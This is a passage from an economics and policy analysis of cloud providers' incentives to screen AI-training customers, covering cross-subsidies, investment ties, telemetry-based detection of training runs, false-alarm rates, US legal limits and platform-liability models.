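The calculation assumes that the provider would lose all its catalogue sales if it refused the training run. But a developer that has to train elsewhere may still want to sell through the provider's catalogue, because the provider's customers are there. If the provider kept half the catalogue profit, refusing a run at the discounted price would cost it only $10 million. If it kept more than two-thirds, it would make more money by refusing. So the catalogue gives a provider a reason to tolerate a troublesome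 training customer only to the extent that the developer would otherwise withdraw its model from the catalogue.

The link between training a model and selling it has weakened in at least one important case. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had exclusive rights to its models. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft has given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Another provider can now hope to sell a model that OpenAI trained on Microsoft's machines.

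Published figures also suggest that $60 million is generous for a contract of this size. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would be 6–10% lower if it excluded the cloud providers' cut. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If the 6–10% range held for that period, the cloud providers' cut was between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion, or 8–13% of the $12.1 billion that Anthropic spent. At that rate, a developer that spent $200 million on computing would also bring in $16–27 million of commission for cloud providers, some of which would cover their costs.

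This rough calculation mixes several providers together and leaves out what catalogue customers spend on other services, which could be large. Still, if the catalogue profit in the example were $20 million instead of $60 million, the provider would break even only at a price of $140 million, so commission alone would not justify renting chips far below cost.

Developers can also help a provider's other customers by improving its chips. Anthropic has worked with Amazon on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. A participant in one of the partnerships told the FTC that designing chips jointly had given the provider more performance for its money. At least one provider also wanted to make sure a major developer was not training only on a competitor's chips.

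A catalogue benefits both developers and customers, so it is not obvious which side the provider should subsidise. Developers told the FTC that they wanted access to the clouds' business customers. A little-known developer probably needs those customers more than they need its model, and the provider has no reason to offer it cheap chips. Leading developers are in a stronger position because buyers may choose a cloud partly for their models.

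### How providers pay for developers

The simplest payment is a credit, which is free computing up to a dollar limit. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer credits to start-ups. In most cases these are ordinary introductory offers and have nothing to do with two-sidedness. Suppose a provider gives 100 start-ups $100,000 of credits each, and honouring them costs it $8 million. If five of the start-ups grow into customers worth $2 million each in profit, the provider earns $10 million, which more than covers the cost. The offer would work just as well for a provider with no catalogue.

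Larger customers get discounts. Google has advertised about 56% off some of its AI machines to customers who commit to three years. The FTC found that providers gave their AI partners some discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones. It did not collect data on what other large customers had negotiated privately, so nobody can tell from the study whether the partners were getting a cross-subsidy or the kind of discount any very large buyer would get. Finding out would require comparing the partners with customers who buy as much computing but sell nothing in the catalogue.

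Cloud providers also invest in AI developers. By the time of the FTC's January 2025 report, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The developers agreed to spend much of the money with the investor, which the FTC calls circular spending. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon, before Amazon's latest investment, and at least $3 billion with Google. One company said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

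Circular spending can hide the real price of computing. Suppose a provider buys $4 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the $4 billion renting the provider's chips. If serving the developer costs the provider 80 cents for each dollar of rent, the provider gets the shares for $3.2 billion. If the shares are worth $4 billion, the developer has paid full price and the provider has made its normal profit. If they are worth only $2.5 billion, the provider has supplied the computing at a loss of $700 million, even though the invoices show the full price.

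Providers may also receive a share of the developer's revenue. The FTC cites press reports that all three partnerships had such agreements, and that they covered the developer's direct sales as well. A provider with a share of all revenue earns money wherever the model sells, whereas a commission on catalogue sales earns it money only when its own customers buy the model there. Revenue sharing therefore brings the provider's interest closer to a shareholder's.

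The contracts of 2026 follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that regardless of how much its customers use. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it. The commitments therefore protect a provider if Anthropic's business shrinks, but would not obviously protect one that refused to supply the chips.

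Suppliers have also begun to lend to their customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A supplier with terms like these has a direct interest in its customer's success.

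### Catalogue sales, ownership and dependence

There are at least three separate motives for a cloud provider to go easy on a large AI developer, and different motives apply to different developers. People often give only one, such as "they are partners" or "it is their biggest customer".

A cross-side effect gives the provider a reason to keep developers whose models attract buyers, whether or not the provider owns part of the developer. This reason doesn't apply to a company that trains a model for its own use, however much computing it rents.

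An ownership stake gives the provider a reason to protect the developer's value, even if the developer sells nothing through the catalogue. Suppose the provider in the earlier example owns 10% of the developer, and refusing the training run would delay the next model and cut the developer's value by $500 million. The provider would then lose $50 million on its shares, on top of the total margin.

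A stake in a developer may also give a provider a reason to refuse to serve that developer's rivals. FTC staff raised the possibility of a provider limiting other developers' access to computing. Such a provider might readily turn customers away, but not because of the harm they could do.

A provider can depend on a large buyer even without a catalogue or shares. If it has built data centres for one customer, it can't recover the cost of the buildings and chips by refusing to serve that customer. If only $50 million of the $160 million in the example goes on electricity, staff and other expenses that the provider would avoid by refusing, it would lose far more than the total margin suggests.

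How much more depends on whether anyone else wants the chips. One provider told the FTC that if its partner failed, it could rent the capacity to others or use it itself. If ordinary customers were waiting to pay $200 million for the same chips, the provider would lose nothing by refusing the discounted developer, because it would earn $40 million from the replacement, the same amount it would give up.

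All the cases below have a discounted price of $140 million, except the first. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Rent lost | Cost saved | Catalogue profit lost | Other effects | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 200 | 160 | 60 | none | 100 |
| Discounted price | 140 | 160 | 60 | none | 40 |
| Half the catalogue profit survives | 140 | 160 | 30 | none | 10 |
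| Another customer takes the chips | 140 | 160 | 60 | gain of 40 | 0 |
| Provider owns 10% of the developer | 140 | 160 | 60 | loss of 50 | 90 |
| Chips already paid for, no other customer | 140 | 50 | 60 | none | 150 |

Company accounts give some idea of how strong these motives are. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. In the financial year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, estimates that this was about 70% of Microsoft's revenue from AI. So Microsoft as a whole could survive the loss of OpenAI, but its AI business would lose most of its revenue.

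The $24.1 billion combines Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue with what OpenAI paid for services. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, said that the larger the part that came from services, the better he would think of Microsoft's AI business. The split also matters for policing, because Microsoft could in principle rent somebody else the chips OpenAI uses, but it could not replace its share of OpenAI's revenue that way.

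Amazon's ownership stake in Anthropic stands out. Fortune (2026) put it at about $74 billion on paper, based on an April filing. Anthropic had also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon was selling Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, so Amazon had all three motives in the same relationship. In the second quarter of 2026, according to 陆, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its ordinary operations, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. That is about half of what Anthropic has committed to pay it for computing. These gains are on paper, and refusing a single training run would put only part of them at risk. But even a 1% fall in the value of a $74 billion holding would cost Amazon $740 million, more than the whole rent for a training run of 10^26 operations.

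A cloud provider's stake in an AI developer does not necessarily give it control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A provider may also invest in more than one developer. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A provider that owns part of several leading developers has less reason to favour one over the others, but it has a reason to avoid conflict with any of them.

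None of this applies to a little-known company that rents 30,000 chips from a neocloud, trains a model and sells it directly. The neocloud has no catalogue and no shares in the company, and if chips are scarce it can find another customer. By refusing the company, it would lose at most the ordinary profit on the rent. A provider acting only in its own interest would therefore lose least by refusing newcomers and most by refusing its largest partners, which are also the companies best able to train the most powerful models.

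## What a provider can see of a customer's training run, and what looking costs

A provider has to recognise harmful customers before it can refuse them. Heim and colleagues list the information it could use, from least to most intrusive: details about the customer, billing records, measurements of a whole cluster of machines, measurements inside each machine, and the customer's code and data. Providers usually promise not to look at the code and data. Heim and colleagues claim that a provider can tell from the rest what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it uses.

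### Names, bills and chip-hours

A provider usually knows a customer's name, billing address, bank or card details, and IP addresses, though customers can fake much of this. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying the stricter checks that banks run on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company and its ultimate owners. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, so a provider could afford these checks for each one that does. The checks would identify the customer but wouldn't show what it is training.

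Billing records are much harder to fake, because the provider owns the machines and counts the hours. They set an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days could perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations, with every chip running at peak speed throughout. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the total is about 7 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take a utilisation of 58%, so the provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer crossed that threshold.

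Counters on the chips could measure a customer's total computing use, but not how the customer divided it. The same chip-hours could go into one large training run, a dozen small ones, or answering users' questions. One provider's records can also be incomplete, because a customer may use other providers or its own machines.

### Power and network traffic

A provider can look at the pattern of its chips' activity to find out what they are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, drawing less power during the pause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

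Heim and colleagues gave two main pieces of evidence that providers could use such patterns. They interviewed six providers, who said they already often collected this kind of data to improve their services. They also cited a 2022 test in which software distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They acknowledged that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such tests themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

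Later tests are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 different jobs on nine chip models, including language model training, image generation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, and trained a classifier to identify the training jobs. It also worked on chip models that were not in its training data. However, their largest machines had eight chips, far fewer than 30,000.

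Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. They could recognize training mainly by its parameter updates, which don't happen when a model is only answering questions. A provider probably doesn't need a probe, since it can usually trust readings from its own machines. The probe would be more useful to a regulator who doesn't trust the provider.

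Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning they control all the software on the machine. The provider may then be unable to read the chips' counters, but it still controls the network. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a tool that groups together chips that send data to one another and uses the timing of that traffic to work out when each training step ends. The tool has been used on a commercial training platform since October 2024 to help engineers find out why some jobs ran slowly.

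| Test | Source of the data | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips | Up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by a chip | One chip | 97% accuracy at separating training, serving and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power drawn by a data centre | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised training found; 1% false alarms |
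| Jiang and colleagues | Network traffic | Working platform with hundreds of users | All training jobs identified from one minute of data |

The tool in the last row got its perfect score on a platform that exists to train language models, so it only had to tell one training job from another, not training from other work. That would still help a provider distinguish one large run from a dozen small ones. The meter in the data centre result detects a regular cycle of power use, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off.

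The claim about type and amount looks sound for large, undisguised training runs. Disguised training is harder to recognise, though disguising it usually makes it slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification works only as long as training and serving leave distinct traces, and that the two may converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from answers it generates itself, so part of the training is the same work as serving users.

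### What the model is for

None of these measurements shows a model's purpose. Suppose two companies each rent 30,000 H100s for 96 days to train a model that finds flaws in software. One plans to sell it to banks that want to repair their own systems, and the other to anyone, including the gang that attacks the hospitals. Their chip-hours, power use and network traffic could be identical. So could their code and data, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The companies differ in whom they sell to, and they start selling only after the run ends.

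Code and data would at least show what went into a model and how its developer tested it, but providers have deliberately made it hard for themselves to look. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), Lu (2025) reviews the three largest cloud companies' promises to customers. All three offer encryption, with keys that customers can hold themselves, and confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data inaccessible even to the cloud company while the chip is processing it. Amazon promises not to use customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft says it does not build backdoors or give governments its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services.

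### Tools, staff and confidentiality

The monitoring that slows training least is also the least detailed. Rahman and Tajdari found that taking their nine readings did not measurably slow the chips. They contrast this with a more detailed profiling method that adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Other tools fall in between, such as a profiler mentioned by Jiang and colleagues that slows some large training jobs by 5%. That slowdown would add about $19 million to a training run that costs $360 million in rent.

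A provider also needs staff to build a classifier and update it as new chips and training methods change the patterns it relies on. If software checks customers' declarations, staff will probably spend most of their time investigating unclear cases, and the number of those cases depends on how many false alarms the software raises.

A provider that inspects training runs could lose more money from customers leaving than it spends on tools and staff. Jiang and colleagues report that customers generally keep the details of their training jobs from the platform, including how many machines each job uses. Developers have good reason to be secretive, especially about showing their code to hyperscalers such as Google, which train competing models. If the developer in the earlier made-up example took its $250 million contract elsewhere, the provider would lose $50 million in profit.

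Monitoring can also reveal trade secrets even when the provider doesn't inspect code or data. The tool that Jiang and colleagues built uses network traffic to infer how a customer has divided its model among the chips, which is something customers try to hide. Heim and colleagues call this kind of data non-confidential but concede in a footnote that some of it could expose details of a customer's data. Foreign customers may also worry about who else will see the records. Heim and colleagues report that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

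### False alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if very few customers are harmful. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 large customers are harmful, and that it has a test that catches 95% of harmful customers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.5 of the 10 harmful customers and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. That makes about 110 flags, of which about 9% are right:

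share of flags that are right = (10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

If each flag took an analyst two weeks to investigate, the provider would need about five full-time analysts for a year, which it can afford. But if it cut off every customer the test flagged, it would lose about 100 harmless customers to stop nine or ten harmful ones.

The provider could make the test stricter, so that it flags fewer customers. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer this, whereas a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms. If the stricter test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless customers but caught 80% of harmful ones, there would be 18 flags, and 44% of them would be correct. However, an average of two harmful customers would go undetected, instead of 0.5.

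It helps more to test fewer people. If all 10 harmful customers are among the few that rent enough chips for a very large training run, the provider can ignore everyone else:

| Customers tested | Harmful customers flagged | Harmless customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |

This is a good argument for looking only at the largest customers, provided that the harmful ones really are among them.

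All these figures assume that the provider has a test for harm, which nobody has. The classifiers described above only detect training. If 500 of the 10,000 customers were training large models, including all 10 harmful ones, a classifier that detected large training runs perfectly would flag all 500, and only 2% of those flagged would be harmful. To do better, the provider would have to combine the classifier's results with other information, such as who owns the company and what it plans to sell.

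Watching customers continuously creates further chances for error. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 draws during permitted work, then monitored the chip for anything that looked different. The monitoring produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 30,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 82,000 false alarms a day. A provider would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

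Kimpson also tried leaving idle time out when recording permitted work. The monitor then raised the alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A customer who forgot to declare part of its work could look just like one who was hiding it.

### Legal limits in the United States

How closely a government can make providers inspect training runs depends on the country. In the United States, Lu argues, some requirements are much more likely than others to survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, but courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts and the burden is reasonable. Lu therefore expects courts to accept a duty to report who a customer is, when it trained a model, and how much computing it used.

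A duty to judge the model would be riskier. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs if the model could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal left open how anyone would determine this. A provider would have to judge what a model might do, often without being able to see it. Lu thinks courts would examine such a requirement more strictly.

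Lu's strongest objection is to forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. US courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that making a provider build a backdoor after it has promised privacy forces it to express a view it rejects. This argument is less settled than the one about facts. Other legal scholars think that code that only performs a function isn't protected speech. The FBI tried to make Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone in 2016, but the case ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

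Courts make a similar distinction when they apply the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. They generally give little protection to records that a customer knowingly shares with a company in the ordinary course of business. Those records would probably include bills and usage logs. Lu thinks encrypted files would still be protected.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company is acting for the government. In one case about images of child abuse, Facebook only had to state an independent business purpose for its monitoring. A cloud provider that screens customers to enforce its own rules may therefore be freer to look than one that screens them under government orders. But as Lu points out, providers have shown no public sign of examining what their customers train, so it would be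 hard for them to claim, after a new law passed, that they had already wanted to.

US appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. A cautious provider would therefore have staff review each case its software flags before passing it on, which would make false alarms more expensive.

### The case for fuller access

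Lu concedes that a scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Those who want fuller access can argue that the safest facts to report are also the least informative. For example, Executive Order 14110 had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A provider that sees only chip-hours and network traffic has no good way to check whether a customer's data is DNA or text.

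They can also point out that constitutional limits bind the government, and that a provider could ask for access in its contracts. US courts disagree about whether people give up their privacy by accepting terms of service, partly because hardly anyone reads them. But a developer that signs a $250 million contract has lawyers who read the terms, so its consent would be harder to dispute, though it might not agree to such a clause.

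Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to check more than type and amount, but they consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. They prefer a compromise using confidential computing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes. The customer's code and data stay sealed, and the provider or regulator learns only a particular fact that the hardware has verified, such as that the developer ran a certain safety test or left a certain dataset out. Many data centre chips, including the H100, have the necessary hardware, but nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

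This would avoid the backdoors that Lu objects to and give developers less reason to fear for their trade secrets. Someone would still have to decide which facts to ask for. The developer in the hospital example could prove that it had run every required test and then sell its model to the gang.

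## When a provider gains by screening out harmful customers

Even a provider with a reliable test for harm would need a reason to pay for using it. Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that can spend money to find and remove harmful businesses. Their examples are social networks that carry fraudulent advertisements and online shops that sell dangerous goods. They don't discuss cloud computing, but they note that their analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders or society at large. The platform can therefore stand for a cloud provider, the businesses for its customers, and the victims for outsiders such as the patients in the hospital example.

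### Safe and harmful customers

Most of the provider's customers are safe and some are harmful. Each customer knows which it is, but the provider doesn't. Harmful customers get more out of the service, perhaps because they spend less on safety or sell to buyers whom other sellers turn away.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of customers who are harmful | 0.1 |
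| α_g, α_b | Value of the service to a safe and to a harmful customer | 10 and 12 |
| θ_g, θ_b | Chance that a safe and a harmful customer does harm | 0 and 0.2 |
| d | Size of the harm | 100 |
| w_s | Damages that a customer who does harm actually pays | 0 at first |
| p | Price per customer | The provider chooses |
| e | Screening effort: the share of harmful customers the provider catches | The provider chooses |
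| c(e) | Cost of that effort, per customer | e² |

The numbers are made up, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Hua and Spier leave out the cost of serving a customer, so the values and prices here are net of that cost.

The provider first announces its price and its screening effort, and customers decide whether to apply. It then refuses the harmful customers it catches. The rest pay for the service and use it, and some of them do harm. A court may order those who do harm to pay damages, but a customer with little money is judgment-proof and pays for only a fraction of the harm. For now, nobody can sue the provider.

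### How much screening is worth paying for

A harmful customer gains 12 from the service and does expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so everyone taken together is 8 worse off for each one the provider serves. Welfare per customer, counting the provider, its customers and the outsiders, is

welfare = λ(1 − e)(α_b − θ_b × d) + (1 − λ)(α_g − θ_g × d) − c(e)

It is highest when the cost of a little more effort equals the net harm that the extra effort prevents:

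c′(e) = λ(θ_b × d − α_b)

The right-hand side is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Since c(e) = e², the left-hand side is 2e, so the best effort is 0.4. The provider should catch four in ten harmful customers, because catching more would cost it more than it would gain.

The provider's own profit per customer is

profit = p × (λ(1 − e) + 1 − λ) − c(e)

A small increase in screening effort e changes the provider's profit at a rate of −λp − c′(e). Both terms are losses, because the provider pays for the screening and loses the price p on each customer it catches. As long as p is above zero, the provider's profit is highest when it does no screening.

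With these numbers, the provider charges 10, the most that safe customers will pay. It could get 12 from harmful customers, but there are too few of them to make up for losing everyone else. For every 100 customers, the results are:

| | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 820 |
| Effort of 0.4 | 944 | 836 |
| No harmful customers apply | 900 | 900 |

Screening at the best level would cost the provider 56, with 16 spent on tests and 40 lost from the four customers it refused. It would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by 80, but the provider would receive none of that benefit.

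### Any positive margin is enough

The price in this model corresponds to the total margin, which also includes what a customer's presence earns the provider from others. If the total margin is m, a provider that nobody can sue will pay for screening only if m is negative. In the earlier catalogue example, a training customer had a total margin of $100 million at full price and $40 million at a discount. The provider would make no effort to find out whether the customer was harmful at either price, or even if the margin were $1.

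Cross-subsidies make refusing a customer more expensive, but they aren't needed to explain why a provider doesn't screen, because it would put no effort into screening even without them. They will matter more once the provider faces a penalty, because they raise the margin that the penalty has to outweigh. The explanation also applies to businesses that aren't platforms, which is useful here because chip rental is one-sided. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied the same problem for an ordinary manufacturer whose customers injure other people with its product.

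A shortage of chips can make a provider willing to refuse harmful customers without giving it a reason to look for them. If another customer is waiting to pay the same price, the provider loses nothing by refusing the first one, so it would probably act on a newspaper report that a customer was working for criminals. But it wouldn't pay for tests, since replacing a harmful customer with a safe one would earn it no more money.

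Financial ties could also lead a provider to lie for a developer, which is worse than failing to look at what it is doing. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. A provider that earns only an ordinary margin on a customer has little to gain from lying on that customer's behalf.

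### Price as a screen

A provider might also keep harmful customers out by charging more than they will pay. This costs nothing to administer and doesn't require a test, but it works only if safe customers will pay more than harmful ones.

A customer of type i will pay at most α_i − θ_i × w_s, which is the value of the service minus the damages it expects to pay. In the example, a safe customer will pay 10 and a harmful one 12 − 0.2 × w_s. The two are equal when

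w_s = (α_b − α_g) / (θ_b − θ_g) = 2 / 0.2 = 10

If damages (w_s) are below 10, harmful customers will pay more than safe ones, so any price high enough to deter them would drive away the safe customers first. Above 10, the provider can either charge 10 and serve only the 90 safe customers, for a profit of 900, or cut the price to 12 − 0.2 × w_s and serve all 100. Serving all 100 is more profitable until damages reach 15.

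| Damages w_s | Most a harmful customer will pay | Provider's best price | Profit | Harmful customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 1,000 | Stay |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 1,000 | Stay |
| 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 960 | Stay |
| 14 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 920 | Stay |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 900 | Leave |

When damages are between 10 and 15, the provider could deter every harmful customer for free, but it gives all its customers a discount to keep the harmful ones. Raising damages from 10 to 14 therefore lowers the provider's profit and leaves the harm unchanged. Above 15, the provider's price deters all harmful customers, even though they would pay damages equal to only 15% of the harm they did.

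The middle range is narrow if harmful customers are rare. With these numbers it runs from 10 to 10 + 50λ, so if one customer in a thousand were harmful, it would end at 10.05. A provider wouldn't cut everyone's price for so few customers. The outcome then depends on whether harmful customers expect to pay at least 10. A large developer has the money, but a court would also have to find it responsible for what a criminal did with its model. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay more than 5.

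The analysis so far assumes that every customer pays the same price, but providers negotiate large training contracts individually. Hua and Spier rule out the possibility that a platform charges harmful businesses more once it has found them, and note that a higher price would give it more reason to keep them. If we extend the example so that damages are zero and the provider can charge a harmful customer 12 instead of 10, its most profitable level of effort rises from zero to 0.1. For every 100 customers, it spends 1 on tests, finds one harmful customer on average, and charges that customer an extra 2 instead of refusing service.

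A non-refundable application fee would work much better. Suppose every applicant pays 10 in advance, uses the service at no further charge, and loses the money if the provider catches it. A harmful customer with a chance e of being caught expects to gain (1 − e) × 12 − 10, which is negative if e is more than one-sixth. Screening that catches just over one harmful customer in six would deter all of them, at a cost of less than 3 per 100 customers. Welfare would be about 897, well above the 836 the best screening achieves without such a fee. But the provider's profit would also be about 897, which is less than the 1,000 it can earn by letting everyone in.

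The provider's pricing also affects whether customers choose to become safer. In the example, a safe customer pays 10 for a service worth 10 to it and gains nothing, while a harmful customer gains 2. Hua and Spier analyze a version in which customers can spend money to reduce their chance of turning out harmful, and find that none do so if damages are low.

### Refusing the wrong customers

So far, the provider never refuses a safe customer by mistake. Hua and Spier's appendix adds a number φ, the chance of refusing a safe customer relative to the chance of catching a harmful one. If φ is 0.05, a provider that catches half the harmful customers also refuses 2.5% of the safe ones. In the example, the best effort for everyone together becomes

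e = 0.4 − 4.5 × φ

It falls to 0.175 if φ is 0.05, and to zero if φ is about 0.09. Above that value, screening does more damage than it prevents, even after counting the harm to outsiders.

This problem is much worse when harmful customers are rare. The earlier test caught 95% of harmful customers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If a provider with 10 harmful customers among 10,000 refused everyone the test flagged, it would prevent a net loss of 9.5 × 8 = 76 but lose about 100 harmless customers worth 10 each, or about 1,000 in total. Automatic refusal would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from each harmful customer were at least about 117, instead of 20. Some AI models could do that much damage, but for ordinary risks the provider would need to investigate flagged customers before refusing them.

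False alarms make screening even less attractive to the provider, which loses 10 whenever it turns away a safe customer, even one who immediately rents the same chips elsewhere. In that case, the total loss across everyone is small, so a provider acting in its own interest would try too hard to avoid false alarms.

### When other customers suffer the harm

Hua and Spier also study marketplaces where buyers can decline to buy. Buyers who fear harm offer less, so sellers pay the platform less, and the platform loses money on the sellers who cause the fear. How much it loses depends on δ, the share of the harm that buyers take into account, which is 1 when the harm falls entirely on buyers who understand the risk and 0 when buyers are unaware of the risk or the harm falls on other people.

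A catalogue of AI models is a reasonable example. Suppose a model is worth 12 to a buyer, and a careful developer spends 2 protecting buyers' data while a careless one spends nothing. Buyers can't tell the two apart. Each careless developer pays the provider 10 but reduces what buyers will pay by 20 × δ in total, so the provider's total margin on it is 10 − 20 × δ.

| δ | Total margin on a harmful developer | Provider's effort | Best effort for everyone |
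|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | −4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The provider begins to screen when buyers take more than half the harm into account. When buyers take all of it into account, the provider screens too much. Removing a harmful developer saves the provider 10, but the total benefit is only 8 because the developer loses the 2 it was gaining. The waste is small in this example, about 1 for every 100 developers.

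These results hold only if buyers can see how hard the provider screens. If they can't, screening more than buyers expect gains the provider nothing, because buyers will still offer the same prices. The provider then does best by not screening at all, whatever the value of δ, and buyers learn to expect that. If δ is 1, its profit is 800 per 100 developers, compared with 825 if it could show buyers that it screened. It would therefore pay up to 25 per 100 developers for an outside auditor whom buyers trusted.

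*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) raises a similar concern about platforms that rate their sellers. In its model, a platform that can label sellers accurately at no cost does best by labelling every good seller as good, but it may also label some bad sellers as good because their sales bring in revenue too.

In principle, δ could make a hyperscaler careful about the worst harms. A hyperscaler has so many business customers that any large attack would probably hurt some of them. The total margin turns negative once δ is greater than the price divided by the expected harm. If the expected harm were 100 times the price, the margin would turn negative once buyers took more than 1% of that harm into account.

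However, harm lowers what buyers will pay a provider only if they can avoid the harm by leaving. Someone who stops buying from a careless developer is safer, but a hospital group that moves its records to another cloud provider is just as exposed to a gang whose tools came from a model trained on the first provider's chips. The hospital group has no reason to offer the first provider less, so δ is close to zero for this kind of harm, even when the victim is the provider's own customer. A chip-rental provider does have a financial reason to act against a customer who breaks into other customers' machines or slows down the network they share, because the affected customers would be better off elsewhere.

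### How the type of fee affects the rules

Platforms set many rules besides whom to exclude, and how they charge affects which rules they prefer. *Platform Governance* (Teh, 2022) compares marketplaces that charge a fixed amount per sale, a percentage of the price, or a fee for joining. It looks at rules that change both how much buyers benefit from the marketplace and how hard its sellers compete.

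Suppose an online games shop is considering stricter quality checks. It now sells 100,000 games at $20 each. With the checks, buyers could find a good game more easily, so sellers would have to cut their prices to $16, and sales would rise to 115,000. If the shop charges $3 per game, its income rises from $300,000 to $345,000, so it adopts the checks. If it instead takes 30% of the price, its income falls from $600,000 to $552,000, so it doesn't adopt them.

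The first shop cares about the number of sales, while the second cares about something close to its sellers' profits. Teh puts Steam, the leading shop for PC games, in the second group. Steam takes a 30% commission, its developers have almost no cost per copy, and it has reportedly been reluctant to adopt cheap measures that would raise the average quality of its games. This bias arises only when the commission is fixed, because a shop that could change it would adopt the checks and take a bigger share of the lower price. Teh also finds that a platform tends to spend too little on costly improvements, because it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit.

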